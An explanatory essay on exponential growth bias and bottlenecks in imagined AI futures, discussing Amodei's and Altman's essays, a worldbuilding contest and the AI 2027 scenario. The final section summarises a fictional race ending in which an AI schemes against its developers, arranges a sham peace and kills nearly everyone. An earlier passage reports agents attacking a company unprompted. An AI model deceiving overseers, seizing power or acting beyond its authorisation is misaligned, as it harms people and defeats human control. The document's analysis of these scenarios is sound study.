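# Exponential growth bias and human-paced change in imagined AI futures

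## The question and the arithmetic behind it

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate a quantity that grows by a constant percentage per period. In laboratory experiments, people asked to project such a quantity usually guess too low, often as if it grew by the same amount each period. In many descriptions of the world after advanced artificial intelligence (AI), science and technology advance rapidly while politics, economies and customs change over years or generations, much as they do now. It is disputed whether the slow social change in these descriptions comes from the same error or from real limits on how fast people and institutions can change.

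In a typical imagined AI future, researchers use AI to make a century's worth of discoveries in ten years. In that time, voters go to the polls two or three times, diplomats finish perhaps one large treaty, and families keep the wedding and mourning customs they grew up with. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, envisions 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years, but his hopes for government are far more cautious.

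The pairing looks odd because the last century's science arrived together with its wars, constitutions and social movements. To illustrate this, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) compresses the events of 1925 to 2025 into a single decade. Astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. The Second World War takes about seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to settle on his answer to Khrushchev's ultimatum. If every process sped up tenfold, history would take the same course, only sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that everything would speed up equally, because human thought, learning and conversation are hard to hurry. They therefore offer a second version, in which technology advances at its historical speed but everybody is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, which is equivalent to speeding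 up technology alone.

One explanation for the slow half is that authors misjudge compounding. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who has long forecast accelerating technology, told the Academy of Achievement in an interview that people agree that change is accelerating but still expect the next 50 years to bring 50 years of progress at today's rate. He calls this the "intuitive linear view". When critics tell him that self-replicating nanotechnology is a hundred years away, he agrees that it needs a hundred years of progress at today's rate, but says that this much progress will take only 25 years. For that to be right, the rate of progress has to double about every seven and a half years. On this account, a writer who speeds up science but keeps parliament at its present pace has corrected the linear view only for science. But Kurzweil is talking about technology, and his argument gives no reason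 to think that parliaments speed up at all.

The other explanation is that institutions, matter and social life really are slower than software. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) lists some things that greater intelligence cannot speed up: learning what a drug does over decades of use, reaching the constitutional date of an election, and turning a stranger into an old friend. Each is a bottleneck, a slow step that limits the whole process however fast the other steps become. Anthropic expects bottlenecks to set the pace of change that most people feel, even if AI research goes as fast as computers allow.

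Both explanations can be true of the same sentence. Suppose a country votes every four years and some AI capability doubles every year. A writer who keeps the four-year interval may be right, since the law fixes the date. But the capability grows sixteenfold between elections. A writer who linearises, treating growth by a constant percentage as growth by a constant amount, will expect about fivefold growth and imagine a campaign over much smaller issues than the real one.

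The two explanations also require different evidence. If people are making an error, they should also underestimate quantities that don't depend on institutions, such as the balance of a savings account, and should revise their views once they see the calculation. Someone who appeals to a bottleneck has to name the slow step, estimate how much of the total time it takes, and explain why nobody will shorten it. The claim that "society changes slowly" includes none of these. It describes the past, and someone who hadn't thought about compounding could also make it.

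### Linear, exponential and S-curve growth

Linear growth adds the same amount each period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor each period, so the amount added keeps rising. S-curve growth, also called logistic or sigmoid growth, starts out almost exponentially, slows after an inflection point and levels off below a ceiling. Here are ten periods of each, all starting from 1. The exponential series doubles each period, and the S-curve has a ceiling of 100.

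| Period | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Exponential | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
| S-curve | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 14 | 24 | 39 | 56 | 72 | 84 | 91 |

The S-curve values are rounded from the formula 100 × 2^t / (99 + 2^t), where t is the period number. The curve's inflection point is at half the ceiling, between periods 6 and 7. The steps between periods grow until that point, then shrink from 17 to 16, then 12, then 7.

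All three series make the same first step, from 1 to 2. Someone who has seen only that step can't tell them apart, and a straight line is the simplest guess. By period 3 the straight line is clearly too low, but the exponential and the S-curve still differ by only about 7 percent, which a rough measurement could easily hide. With a ceiling of 10,000 instead of 100, the S-curve would reach about 929 in period 10, compared with 1,024 for the exponential. No physical quantity grows exponentially forever, but a forecaster can't work out from that alone when this one will slow. The lack of a slowdown so far is also weak evidence that growth will stay exponential, because an S-curve far below its ceiling looks much the same. Anthropic acknowledges that its own upward trends may turn out to be S-curves, and adds that it has not yet seen them bend.

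Straight-line thinking can also give too high an answer. A forecaster at period 7 of the S-curve, which has just risen by 17, will predict 107 for period 10 by adding 17 each period. The true value is 91. Whether linearising leads to underestimates depends on the curve and the forecaster's position on it, so anyone alleging exponential growth bias needs an independent reason to think that the growth will continue.

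### Doubling time

The doubling time of a quantity is the time it takes to double. If the quantity grows by a fraction g per period, it has grown by a factor of (1 + g)^T after T periods. Setting that factor equal to 2 and solving for T gives

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. At 7 percent a year, g is 0.07, and T is 0.693 / 0.0677, or about 10.2 years. Dividing 70 by the percentage gives nearly the same answer, 10 years, and is easy to do in one's head.

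The error from assuming linear growth gets much larger the further ahead one looks. At 7 percent a year, 100 dollars grows to 197 dollars after ten years, while someone who adds 7 dollars a year expects 170, which is a modest error. After fifty years the true figure is about 2,950 dollars and the linear estimate is 450. A person can therefore spend a lifetime making short-term estimates this way, be roughly right every time, and have no warning that the method fails over fifty years.

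Speeding up a process has the same effect as looking further ahead. A quantity that doubles every ten years doubles once in a decade. If its doubling time falls to one year, it doubles ten times in a decade and grows about a thousandfold. A guess that was good enough for a decade of ordinary economic growth becomes useless for a decade of growth this fast.

### Amdahl's law

The usual mathematics for bottlenecks comes from computer design. Amdahl (1967) was arguing against the idea that engineers should get more speed by joining many processors together. About 40 percent of the instructions in real production runs, he observed, went on managing data, and most of that work had to happen in sequence. Even with generous assumptions about trimming it, this overhead alone would hold a machine to five to seven times the speed of sequential processing. His paper contained no equations. In its modern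 form the law reads

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the original working time that can be accelerated and s is the factor by which it accelerates. The denominator is the new total time, when the old total counts as 1. The untouched part still takes 1 − p, and the accelerated part shrinks from p to p/s.

A hypothetical medical project used to take ten years, with nine spent on analysis and design and one on a trial with patients. AI makes the analysis and design a hundred times faster but does not shorten the trial. Then p = 0.9 and s = 100, and the speed-up is 1 / (0.1 + 0.009), or about 9.2. The nine years shrink to about 33 days, but the project still takes thirteen months. Making the AI ten times faster again raises the speed-up only to 9.9, and no increase in AI speed can take it past 10 while the trial lasts a year. With the original hundredfold gain, cutting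 the trial to six months would raise the speed-up to about 17.

The trial took up 10 percent of the old project's time and takes up 92 percent of the new one's. People who work on the accelerated project will spend nearly all their time waiting for patients and may well describe their field as slow, although it now delivers results nine times as fast. So a story about the future can be full of waiting and still describe very rapid change. But a century of work in a decade is a tenfold speed-up, and if the slow steps keep their old length, they can have made up at most a tenth of the original time. An author who promises that speed-up while leaving many slow steps in place should explain how the numbers fit.

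Gustafson (1988) objected in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* that the formula calculates how much faster a fixed task would run, which computer users seldom need to know. At Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, where he worked, scientists with a larger machine ran a more detailed simulation in about the same time, and the sequential part hardly grew. By Gustafson's method, the medical team would keep its ten-year schedule, completing 900 years' worth of analysis and design in nine years and still running its one-year trial. It would do about ninety times as much work in the same period.

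The two calculations are compatible because Amdahl's law gives the time needed to finish a fixed job, while Gustafson's gives the amount of work done in a fixed time. Amdahl's law applies to a patient waiting for one particular drug, while a historian counting all the discoveries of a decade will find something closer to Gustafson's figure. Politics fits neither law neatly. Staff with AI could draft far more bills between two elections, but legislators would still have to read them, bargain and vote, and their capacity to do so does not grow with the number of processors.

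In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse make a related argument about science as a whole. They accept that experiments, laboratory equipment and drug trials will slow research, but reply that overall progress is an average across fields, so the slowest field does not set the pace. Even if medicine and high-energy physics made no progress at all, mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could still advance enough for overall progress to amount to a century's worth in ten years. This is a fair answer about total progress, but it does not apply when a result depends on every step in a chain, as a safe drug does. A decade that brought a century of mathematics and no medicine would also feel very different from the one most optimistic authors describe.

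They also expect that researchers with abundant cognitive labor would choose better experiments, run more of them in parallel and replace some with simulations. If so, p would rise. Amdahl's law holds for any given value of p, but it can't be used to predict which slow steps will stay slow. Amdahl himself remarked that engineers had overcome one obstacle after another in sequential computers, though it was never easy to foresee how. At Anthropic, by contrast, employees using AI now produce so much code that human review has become a new bottleneck.

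### Four clocks

The slow steps in imagined AI futures are slow for different reasons, so it helps to sort them by what sets their pace.

Computation is the fastest kind of work. It covers calculation, writing software, checking proofs and running simulations. Better chips and programs shorten the time each step takes, and more machines allow more of the work to run at once.

Physical experiments take time, and so does building factories and power stations. Amodei, who has a background in biology, points out that bacteria and cells need days or weeks to grow, animal experiments can take months, and studies of people often take years. Money, robots and parallel work can shorten much of this, but learning a treatment's ten-year effects in one year requires an early sign that reliably predicts them.

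Terms, notice periods, hearings and ratifications limit how fast institutions can act. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the US Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company had announced its trial results. This was possibly in part because the agency must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. Legislators could reduce that to five days. Because people can change such rules, institutional delays are easier to remove than biological ones, but also harder to predict.

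The last clock is the pace of human lives. Children take years to grow up, professionals take years to learn their work and to trust new tools, and generations are usually 20 to 30 years apart. This clock sets the speed when a custom changes mainly because the young replace the old, but it may not when adults change their minds.

Stewart Brand, an American writer, proposed an earlier scheme of this sort in 1999. *Pace Layers Thinking* (Saffo and Brand, 2015) describes six layers of a civilisation, which from fastest to slowest are fashion, commerce, infrastructure, governance, culture and nature. Brand thought that a healthy society needs the slow layers because they keep it stable while the fast ones innovate. In a world with advanced AI, institutional delays may therefore last because people choose to keep them, even when they could abolish them. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the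 negotiations over the Cuban missiles, later wrote that if the government had had to decide within twenty-four hours, it would probably have taken a quite different and much riskier course.

A decision can also move from an institution's pace to machine speed, which is set by computation. This happens if a welfare office lets software settle claims without an official approving each one. A legislature may take three years to pass the law that allows this, but once the law is in force, a six-week wait can shrink to seconds.

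## Essays by AI company leaders that pair fast science with slow politics

In October 2024 Dario Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on how the world might look if "everything goes right" with AI. Its forecasts start from "powerful AI", which he defines as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works on its own for days or weeks, can operate laboratory equipment through a computer, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it could arrive as early as 2026, or much later, and his forecasts mostly cover the five to ten years after it arrives.

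### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei rejects two extreme views of how fast such a system would change the world. The first is that it would transform everything within seconds or days, but building hardware and running experiments takes longer than that. The second is that data and social factors already limit progress so much that extra intelligence would add very little. Amodei credits this worry to the writers Tyler Cowen and Matt Yglesias, though he doubts that either fully believes it. He replies that he can think of hundreds of problems, some of them social, that a large group of very smart people would solve much sooner.

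To find a position in between, Amodei borrows from economics the idea of marginal returns, meaning the extra output from adding a little more of one input while the others stay the same. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains nothing by hiring another pilot. Amodei wants people to ask how much being smarter helps with a given task, how soon it helps, and what runs short once intelligence is plentiful. He names five things that might run short.

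- The outside world has its own speed, as with slow-growing cells. Scientists also often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next, so a project such as curing a cancer may have a minimum length.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them. Greater intelligence would mainly help them build a bigger accelerator sooner.
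- Some systems are too complex to predict. In a chaotic system small errors compound exponentially, so an enormous increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly.
- People impose constraints, through laws on clinical trials, through their habits and through the behavior of governments. Nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators work well, he argues, but regulation or misplaced fear has reduced their impact.
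- Physical laws set limits, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information.

Amodei treats only physical laws as absolute. He expects intelligence to find ways around the other constraints over time, for example by replacing an animal experiment with a cell culture or by helping to improve the clinical trial system. In terms of Amdahl's law, the share of the work that AI can accelerate starts small and grows. But he doesn't estimate how quickly it grows, and whether politics stays slow while science speeds up depends on how quickly AI can loosen the constraints that people impose.

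### Five areas of life

The table sets out what Amodei predicts in each of his five areas, and how he supports the slow part of each prediction.

| Area | Change | Time after powerful AI | Reason for slowness | Support for the slowness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 50 to 100 years of progress; an end to most cancer and nearly all natural infectious disease; lifespan doubled | 5–10 years | Experiments, hardware, trials | Argued in detail |
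| Neuroscience | Cure or prevention of most mental illness | 5–10 years | As in biology | Argued by analogy |
| Poverty | Perhaps half of the health benefits reach the poorest countries; 20 percent annual growth | 5–10 years | Corruption, weak institutions, distrust of treatments | Obstacles argued; fast growth a hope |
| Governance | Democracies lead; autocracies gradually weaken | No separate date | Conflict has two sides, and AI can help both | Direction argued; speed assumed |
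| Work and meaning | A new economic system | "Long run" | Societies settle such questions over time | Assumed from history |

Amodei argues most carefully about biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a tool such as CRISPR gene editing or a new kind of microscope, accounts for more than half of all progress. He thinks many more talented researchers could raise that rate tenfold or more, because the same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many of the discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could edit genes with it. At ten times the current rate, a few years would bring all the biological and medical progress that people would otherwise have made by 2100. Amodei calls this the "compressed 21st century".

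But his examples of late discoveries were delayed for different reasons. CRISPR came late because nobody had the idea, and greater intelligence might well have supplied it. With mRNA vaccines, the scientific community gave too little support to promising research. Millions of AI biologists would shorten that second kind of delay only if they also influenced which projects get funded, or needed so little money that funding decisions didn't matter.

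Amodei is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years but very skeptical of a hundred years in one, even though both would require at least a hundredfold speed-up on average. He is skeptical because each round of experiments has a fixed delay and researchers need several rounds. Working in parallel lets them do more in each round but does not shorten it. If developing a drug takes about a year, as he suggests it could, researchers can complete ten rounds in a decade but only one in a single year.

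That is a proper bottleneck argument, because he identifies the slow step and states how long it takes. It also leads him to the awkward admission that if researchers doubled the human lifespan within the decade, they might not know it yet, since nobody would have had time to live to 150.

His figures for cancer are looser. Death rates have fallen by about 2 percent a year, so he believes human science is already on track to eliminate most cancer this century, and he thinks a reduction of 95 percent or more is possible. But a steady fall of 2 percent a year leaves 13 percent of the original rate after a hundred years, and reaching 5 percent takes about 148 years. Compressing a century of progress into less time would therefore not achieve a 95 percent reduction unless death rates also fell faster than the trend.

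According to Amodei, biologists themselves object that biology would move more slowly, because AI can analyze their data better but can't produce more data or improve its quality ("Garbage in, garbage out"). He answers that they are imagining a tool for data analysis, while he means a virtual biologist that designs experiments, directs people or robots to run them and invents new ways of measuring. His reply addresses the quality of data well but the quantity less completely, because he does not estimate how many laboratories, technicians and robots the virtual biologists would need.

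Amodei applies the same timetable to neuroscience, where he expects progress from new drugs, finer measurement of neurons, better theory and improved therapy. He writes that the world might then "not be visibly different on the outside" although people would feel far better. He hopes that embryo screening will prevent most inherited mental illness, but this would take longer than he allows. A child born after screening in the fifth year would be only five at the end of the decade, and schizophrenia usually appears in the late teens or later.

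Amodei is less confident about poverty, because economies are very complex and people constrain them in many ways. Still, he points out that centrally run campaigns wiped out smallpox, and that a single-dose malaria vaccine would be much easier to distribute than repeated treatment. His figure of 20 percent annual growth adds 10 percent from better economic decisions, which several East Asian countries achieved in the late 20th century, to 10 percent from new technology. He calls this a "dream scenario" that won't happen by default, and says it would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per head in five to ten years. Starting from his figure of $2,000, growth of 20 percent gives about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. The ten-year figure is close to China's level when he wrote, but the five-year figure is far below it. Amodei's five-year estimate is therefore too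 short, the opposite of the error that exponential growth bias would produce.

He also worries that some people will refuse the new treatments, but thinks most will eventually accept them. He observes that individuals tend to adopt health and consumer technology, while the technologies that stall, like nuclear power, usually depend on collective political decisions. This is his best reason for expecting private life to change faster than public life. But public decisions are not always slow, since the eradication of smallpox, his own example, was also a collective effort.

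On governance, he focuses on the direction of change rather than its speed. He sees no strong reason to believe AI favors democracy and peace, since it would also improve propaganda and surveillance. Similar hopes have failed before, when people in 1900 thought they had put war behind them and when American policymakers later expected trade to liberalize China. He proposes that democracies work together to get ahead in AI, use it to secure military superiority, and share its benefits with countries that support them. Uncensored information might then gradually help dissidents in autocracies, in a "long and protracted fight".

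These are reasons to doubt where politics will go, but they don't show that it will get there slowly. Amodei would like an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when democracies had the upper hand, but that moment followed the collapse of communist governments across Europe in about two years. He doesn't consider whether AI could cause an equally sudden change. In his conclusion he includes "a renaissance of liberal democracy and human rights" among the changes that might happen over five to ten years, so the contrast with biology is partly in how much detail he gives. This may be because he has professional experience in biology and neuroscience, but calls himself an informed amateur in economic development and claims no special knowledge of government.

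Some of the change in the essay also happens at a human pace because Amodei prefers it that way. He suggests that AI could advise courts and help citizens get the benefits they are entitled to, but he does not propose replacing judges. He also does not think governments should hand economic policy to an AI, even one that could run it well.

His account of medicine also depends more on law than he admits. He expects the finances of Social Security and Medicare to improve radically as the ratio of workers to retirees changes. But if people lived to 150 and still retired in their sixties, there would be far fewer workers per retiree. Either productivity would have to rise enough to pay for very long retirements, or Congress would have to raise the retirement age roughly as fast as scientists extended life.

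Amodei finds work and meaning the hardest area to predict. He argues that as long as AI does only 90 percent of a job, people will do the remaining 10 percent and become more productive. In the long run, he thinks AI will do nearly everything so cheaply that society will need a different economic system, perhaps with a large basic income. He says that questions like this resolve themselves "only over time and in a decentralized manner", and recalls that civilization has already moved from hunting to farming and from feudalism to industry. Those changes and the spread of the technologies behind them took centuries or longer, so we can't infer from them whether people could make a similar adjustment in ten years, or what would happen if they couldn't.

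Other critics think Amodei's decade is too slow overall, and ask why AI would stay near the level of the best human experts for years after reaching it. In a footnote, he accepts that AI will probably build more powerful AI, but he expects this to matter less than people imagine because other factors will limit what the extra intelligence can do. This reply is reasonable for cell cultures, where he has described a delay, but weaker for politics, where he hasn't described one.

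He also expects some readers to find his predictions "pretty tame". He tells them that tame is good because the pace is probably "close to the limits of what society can absorb without extreme turbulence". This limit describes how much change people can bear, so change could still exceed it and cause that turbulence.

### "The Gentle Singularity"

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, published *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025. A singularity here is a point after which people can no longer predict technological change. Altman writes, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. But Altman expects people to experience the change gradually. According to TechRadar, he writes that "the singularity happens bit by bit" and that after a few decades the gradual changes "will have amounted to something big".

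This has some mathematical basis. An exponential curve rises by the same proportion every year, so someone who compares each gain with what they already have will find one year much like the next. But this holds only for people who adapt as fast as the curve rises, and a legislature tied to a fixed electoral timetable does not adapt that fast.

Altman also predicts that the 2030s "may not be wildly different" in the most important ways. He says people will still love their families, express their creativity, play games and swim in lakes. Taken literally, this is probably true, though Absolutely Agentic's *WTF is the Gentle Singularity?* expresses disbelief at it. People still loved their families and swam in lakes in 1945, as they had in 1935, despite the Second World War. Altman's examples survive almost any upheaval, so their survival is no evidence that this one will be gentle.

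Critics disagreed about how Altman was wrong. Mowshowitz thought the essay offered reassurance when things would go badly by default. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, a newsletter for supporters of faster economic growth, welcomed the optimism but asked whether the timeline was "too cheery and too short".

### Amodei's essays of 2026

Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, is much darker. It keeps his definition of powerful AI but turns to its dangers. He had treated institutions as an uncertain source of progress in 2024, and now treats them as a possible point of failure. Quartz quotes him as finding it "deeply unclear" whether our social, political and technological systems are mature enough for the power they are about to receive. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes a passage in which he puts the critical period for building powerful AI within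 the next several years.

Amodei still did not ask anyone to slow down. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complained that Amodei had affirmed his commitment to the race on the grounds that others would go ahead regardless. Before that, Anthropic had responded to the mismatch between fast science and slow politics by urging everyone else to move faster. After the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, it declared that "we must accelerate our actions to match accelerating AI progress".

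By June 2026, Amodei was writing directly about the speed of institutions. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares AI and politics to the hobbits and Treebeard in *The Lord of the Rings*, a wise, talking tree who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. Amodei writes that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI can go from "an amusing toy" to the full country of geniuses. He judges governments' early measures to be at least a year behind.

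He sees reasons for some of this slowness. Governments have grave powers and usually do better not to use them hastily. Good rules are also hard to write for dangers that haven't yet taken shape, which is why Anthropic at first asked only for transparency. Lawfare quotes him as saying earlier that it is "very easy to set rules about the wrong things" when a technology is advancing rapidly. A lawmaker who waits may therefore learn something, but when progress is exponential, waiting also does more harm each year.

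In 2024 Amodei wrote that a drug that works really well could go from start to finish in about a year. In his June essay, he notes that a typical drug candidate spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, and warns that without reform AI will "simply jam or overload this system". A decade has room for ten rounds of learning with one-year delays, but only one with seven-year delays. Better drugs would shorten the wait somewhat even under the present rules, but the compressed 21st century now depends heavily on regulators changing how they work.

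### "An extra year or two"

In September 2026, Amodei finally proposed slowing AI itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, then having democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, then attempting global coordination.

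Amodei's opinion of AI changed more than his opinion of institutions, which he considered slow in 2024 and still does. In 2024 he expected AI's help in building better AI to matter less than people imagined, and expected intelligence to work around human constraints over time. Two years later he feared that AI's role in building better AI could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems. The 2024 footnote was mainly about the speed of science outside AI, so he may consistently believe that cells will limit progress in medicine while nothing comparable limits progress in AI.

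He writes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to advance alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. He is thinking first of researchers, who could do ten or twenty years of work in that time if AI sped them up tenfold, as he predicts for biology. A legislature would still have only a year or two, and by his estimate Congress can take longer than that to pass a law. He also wants more time for public deliberation but does not say how much the public needs.

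This may be why he doesn't rely on legislation alone. "Unfortunately, passing laws can take time", he writes in a passage quoted by The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, and he urges companies to agree on voluntary standards in the meantime. Altman said he agreed about pacing the frontier, and that this had been a main topic at OpenAI in recent weeks. His agreement is hard to reconcile with a singularity gentle enough for society to adjust to gradually.

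Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial racing makes the risks worse but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially as Anthropic is winning the race. He also argues that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies find profitable. Amodei had written in 2024 that the basic development of AI seemed inevitable. If Karpf is right, political decisions already partly determine the speed of AI, and treating that speed as inevitable understates how much politics can change it.

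A government that wanted to limit the speed of AI development would still need a way to measure it. Amodei takes as his model the SALT talks, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that satellites could count missiles, but a data center where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Inspectors inside the companies might help, but only where governments or companies let them in.

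That November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but suggests legislation to limit AI systems' self-improvement. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the law would impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before a model could move on to its own successor without human involvement. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next leading model by at least six weeks. It will not use any model that advances the frontier for research on making future AI more capable during the first 14 days after training.

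Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days absurdly short. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, would follow once self-improvement took off. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days under the proposed law would total 12 to 18 months, close to Amodei's extra year or two. The real delay would probably be shorter, because researchers could keep working with older models while they waited.

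*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that even a year or two of slowdown is far too little. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which studies how advanced AI might develop. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. He doubts that AI companies will solve alignment quickly by using AI to speed up safety research, and calls their plans for doing so "nebulous". Without that speed-up, researchers, like Congress, would get only a year or two's worth of work from the extra time.

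## Dated scenarios and worldbuilding contests

Amodei's essays give a span of years for medical progress but almost no dates for politics, so it is hard to tell how far governments lag behind laboratories in the future he imagines. Other authors date the events in their scenarios, so a reader can see how often a new AI system appears, how often a government acts, and how long it takes to respond.

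### A contest set in 2045

In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, ran a contest for hopeful visions of a world with advanced AI. According to the institute's *Worldbuilding competition*, 144 teams from 44 countries competed for up to $100,000. Every team had to imagine the year 2045, with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can, having existed for at least five years. In the required scenario, technology is advancing rapidly. The United States, the European Union and China have kept an uneasy balance of power, and India, Africa and South America are becoming major players. There have been no major wars or other global catastrophes, and the future looks bright.

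Entrants therefore could not let AGI start a world war or make one country dominant, however likely either seemed. *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes* asked for plausible and aspirational worlds, and told entrants that they need not describe the most likely future. In *A year-by-year timeline to 2045*, one entrant, dw2 (2022), called the ground rules "attractive". Another, Jackson Wagner, thought that the task was to tell the most realistic story possible under unrealistic constraints.

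The entry form also affected the pace of events. Each team had to supply a timeline with at least two events and one data point (the sample was "GDP rises by 25%") for every year from 2022 to 2045. A team that gave exactly two events a year would average one every six months in both the 2020s and the 2040s, so the number of entries in such a timeline mostly reflects the form's requirements. To show acceleration, the team had to make the later events bigger or add more than two a year.

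But the rules required only peace and a balance between the great powers. Entrants were free to change how countries make laws, how people work and whether nation states matter, and the prize-winners used that freedom.

*Peace Through Prophecy*, by Wagner, Diana Gurvich and Holly Oatley, took second place, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World* (2023). Its political history begins in 2024, when China encourages local governments to automate their paperwork with AI. Some provinces go further and use prediction markets, in which traders bet on what a policy will achieve. These provinces do well, other governments copy them to keep up, and each reform makes the next one easier to pass. Meanwhile, armies adopt AI carelessly. In 2038, American and Chinese systems in the South China Sea react to each other's maneuvers until both countries believe, for about a day, that they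 are being invaded. Talks end this "Flash Crash War" before it becomes a real war, as the contest rules required. Two years later, the powers adopt the Delhi Accords, merge their leading AI projects and restrict everyone else's.

In this world, by 2045, the US Congress debates an index of national well-being instead of passing laws directly. Traders estimate whether each bill would raise the index, and bills with good forecasts pass automatically. That is a larger change to American lawmaking than any in the past century. Yet AI is only slightly above human level five years after the latest date the contest rules allow for AGI, and governments limit its use and set the pace of the technology.

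Wagner did not expect the fast reform in his story to happen. He argued that better institutions take so long to build that reform might help a great deal by 2070 but not by 2030. He included the fast reform to meet the contest's conditions and warned readers not to take it as reassurance.

The other second-prize entry, *Core Central*, came from seven people, most of them at the University of Cambridge. CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) says the team had to write a detailed timeline of how its world arose. In it, a single centralized AGI system becomes the means of governing the world, which, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World*, eventually moves "beyond" nation states. Wagner, in *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*, recommended an entry by a seven-person team of governance researchers, apparently this one, to readers who wanted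 something like a United Nations report. If so, even the sober entry replaced the political order of the last few centuries. A Kenyan team had "digital nations" replace today's countries, and another finalist proposed government by sortition, the choice of officials by lot.

The contest rules may have distorted the speed of the technology more than the speed of the politics. A creator of the third-place entry, *Hall of Mirrors*, told the Future of Life Institute that he expected AGI to progress much more slowly than in his story. He found it "extremely contrived" that people could handle AGI well enough to survive if it arrived even that fast. The rules required AGI by 2040 and a happy ending by 2045, but he thought that in reality a happy ending depended on AGI not arriving by 2040.

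### "AI 2027"

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) had no such rules when they wrote *AI 2027*. They predicted that superhuman AI would have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution, and wrote a story, much of it month by month, of how it might arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, Eli Lifland is a leading competitive forecaster, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the material to make it more engaging. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses each AI system to help develop the next, and its Chinese rival DeepCent.

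| Date | AI milestone | Government decision |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's research 50 percent faster | |
| Mid-2026 | | China centralizes its AI research |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 triples the pace of research | |
| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2 | The US president authorizes cyberattacks on DeepCent and tightens security at OpenBrain |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman programmer | |
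| May 2027 | | The White House accepts that AGI is probably near; security rules tighten again |
| July 2027 | OpenBrain releases a cheaper Agent-3-mini to the public | |
| August 2027 | | The White House plans for an AI arms race |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher | |
| October 2027 | | Officials and company leaders form an oversight committee |
| *Race ending:* November 2027 | Agent-5 | |
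| 2029 | Consensus-1, a joint successor to the American and Chinese AIs | The United States and China make a deal |
| *Slowdown ending:* late 2027 | OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 | The president moves rivals' computing power to OpenBrain |
| February 2028 | Safer-3 | |
| April 2028 | Safer-4 | |
| July 2028 | | The United States and China make a deal |
| November 2028 | | Presidential election |

The two endings split in October 2027. Researchers have found evidence that Agent-4 is working against OpenBrain's intentions, somebody leaks this to the press, and the new committee must choose whether to keep using it. In the race ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4, which designs Agent-5 to serve its own aims. Agent-5 gives excellent advice, and officials come to rely on it. The 2029 peace deal between the United States and China is a sham arranged by the two countries' AIs. In mid-2030 the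 AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the committee brings in outside researchers, who replace Agent-4 with a series of models whose reasoning people can read. The United States then reaches a deal with China and the world becomes very rich, although a handful of people hold enormous power over it.

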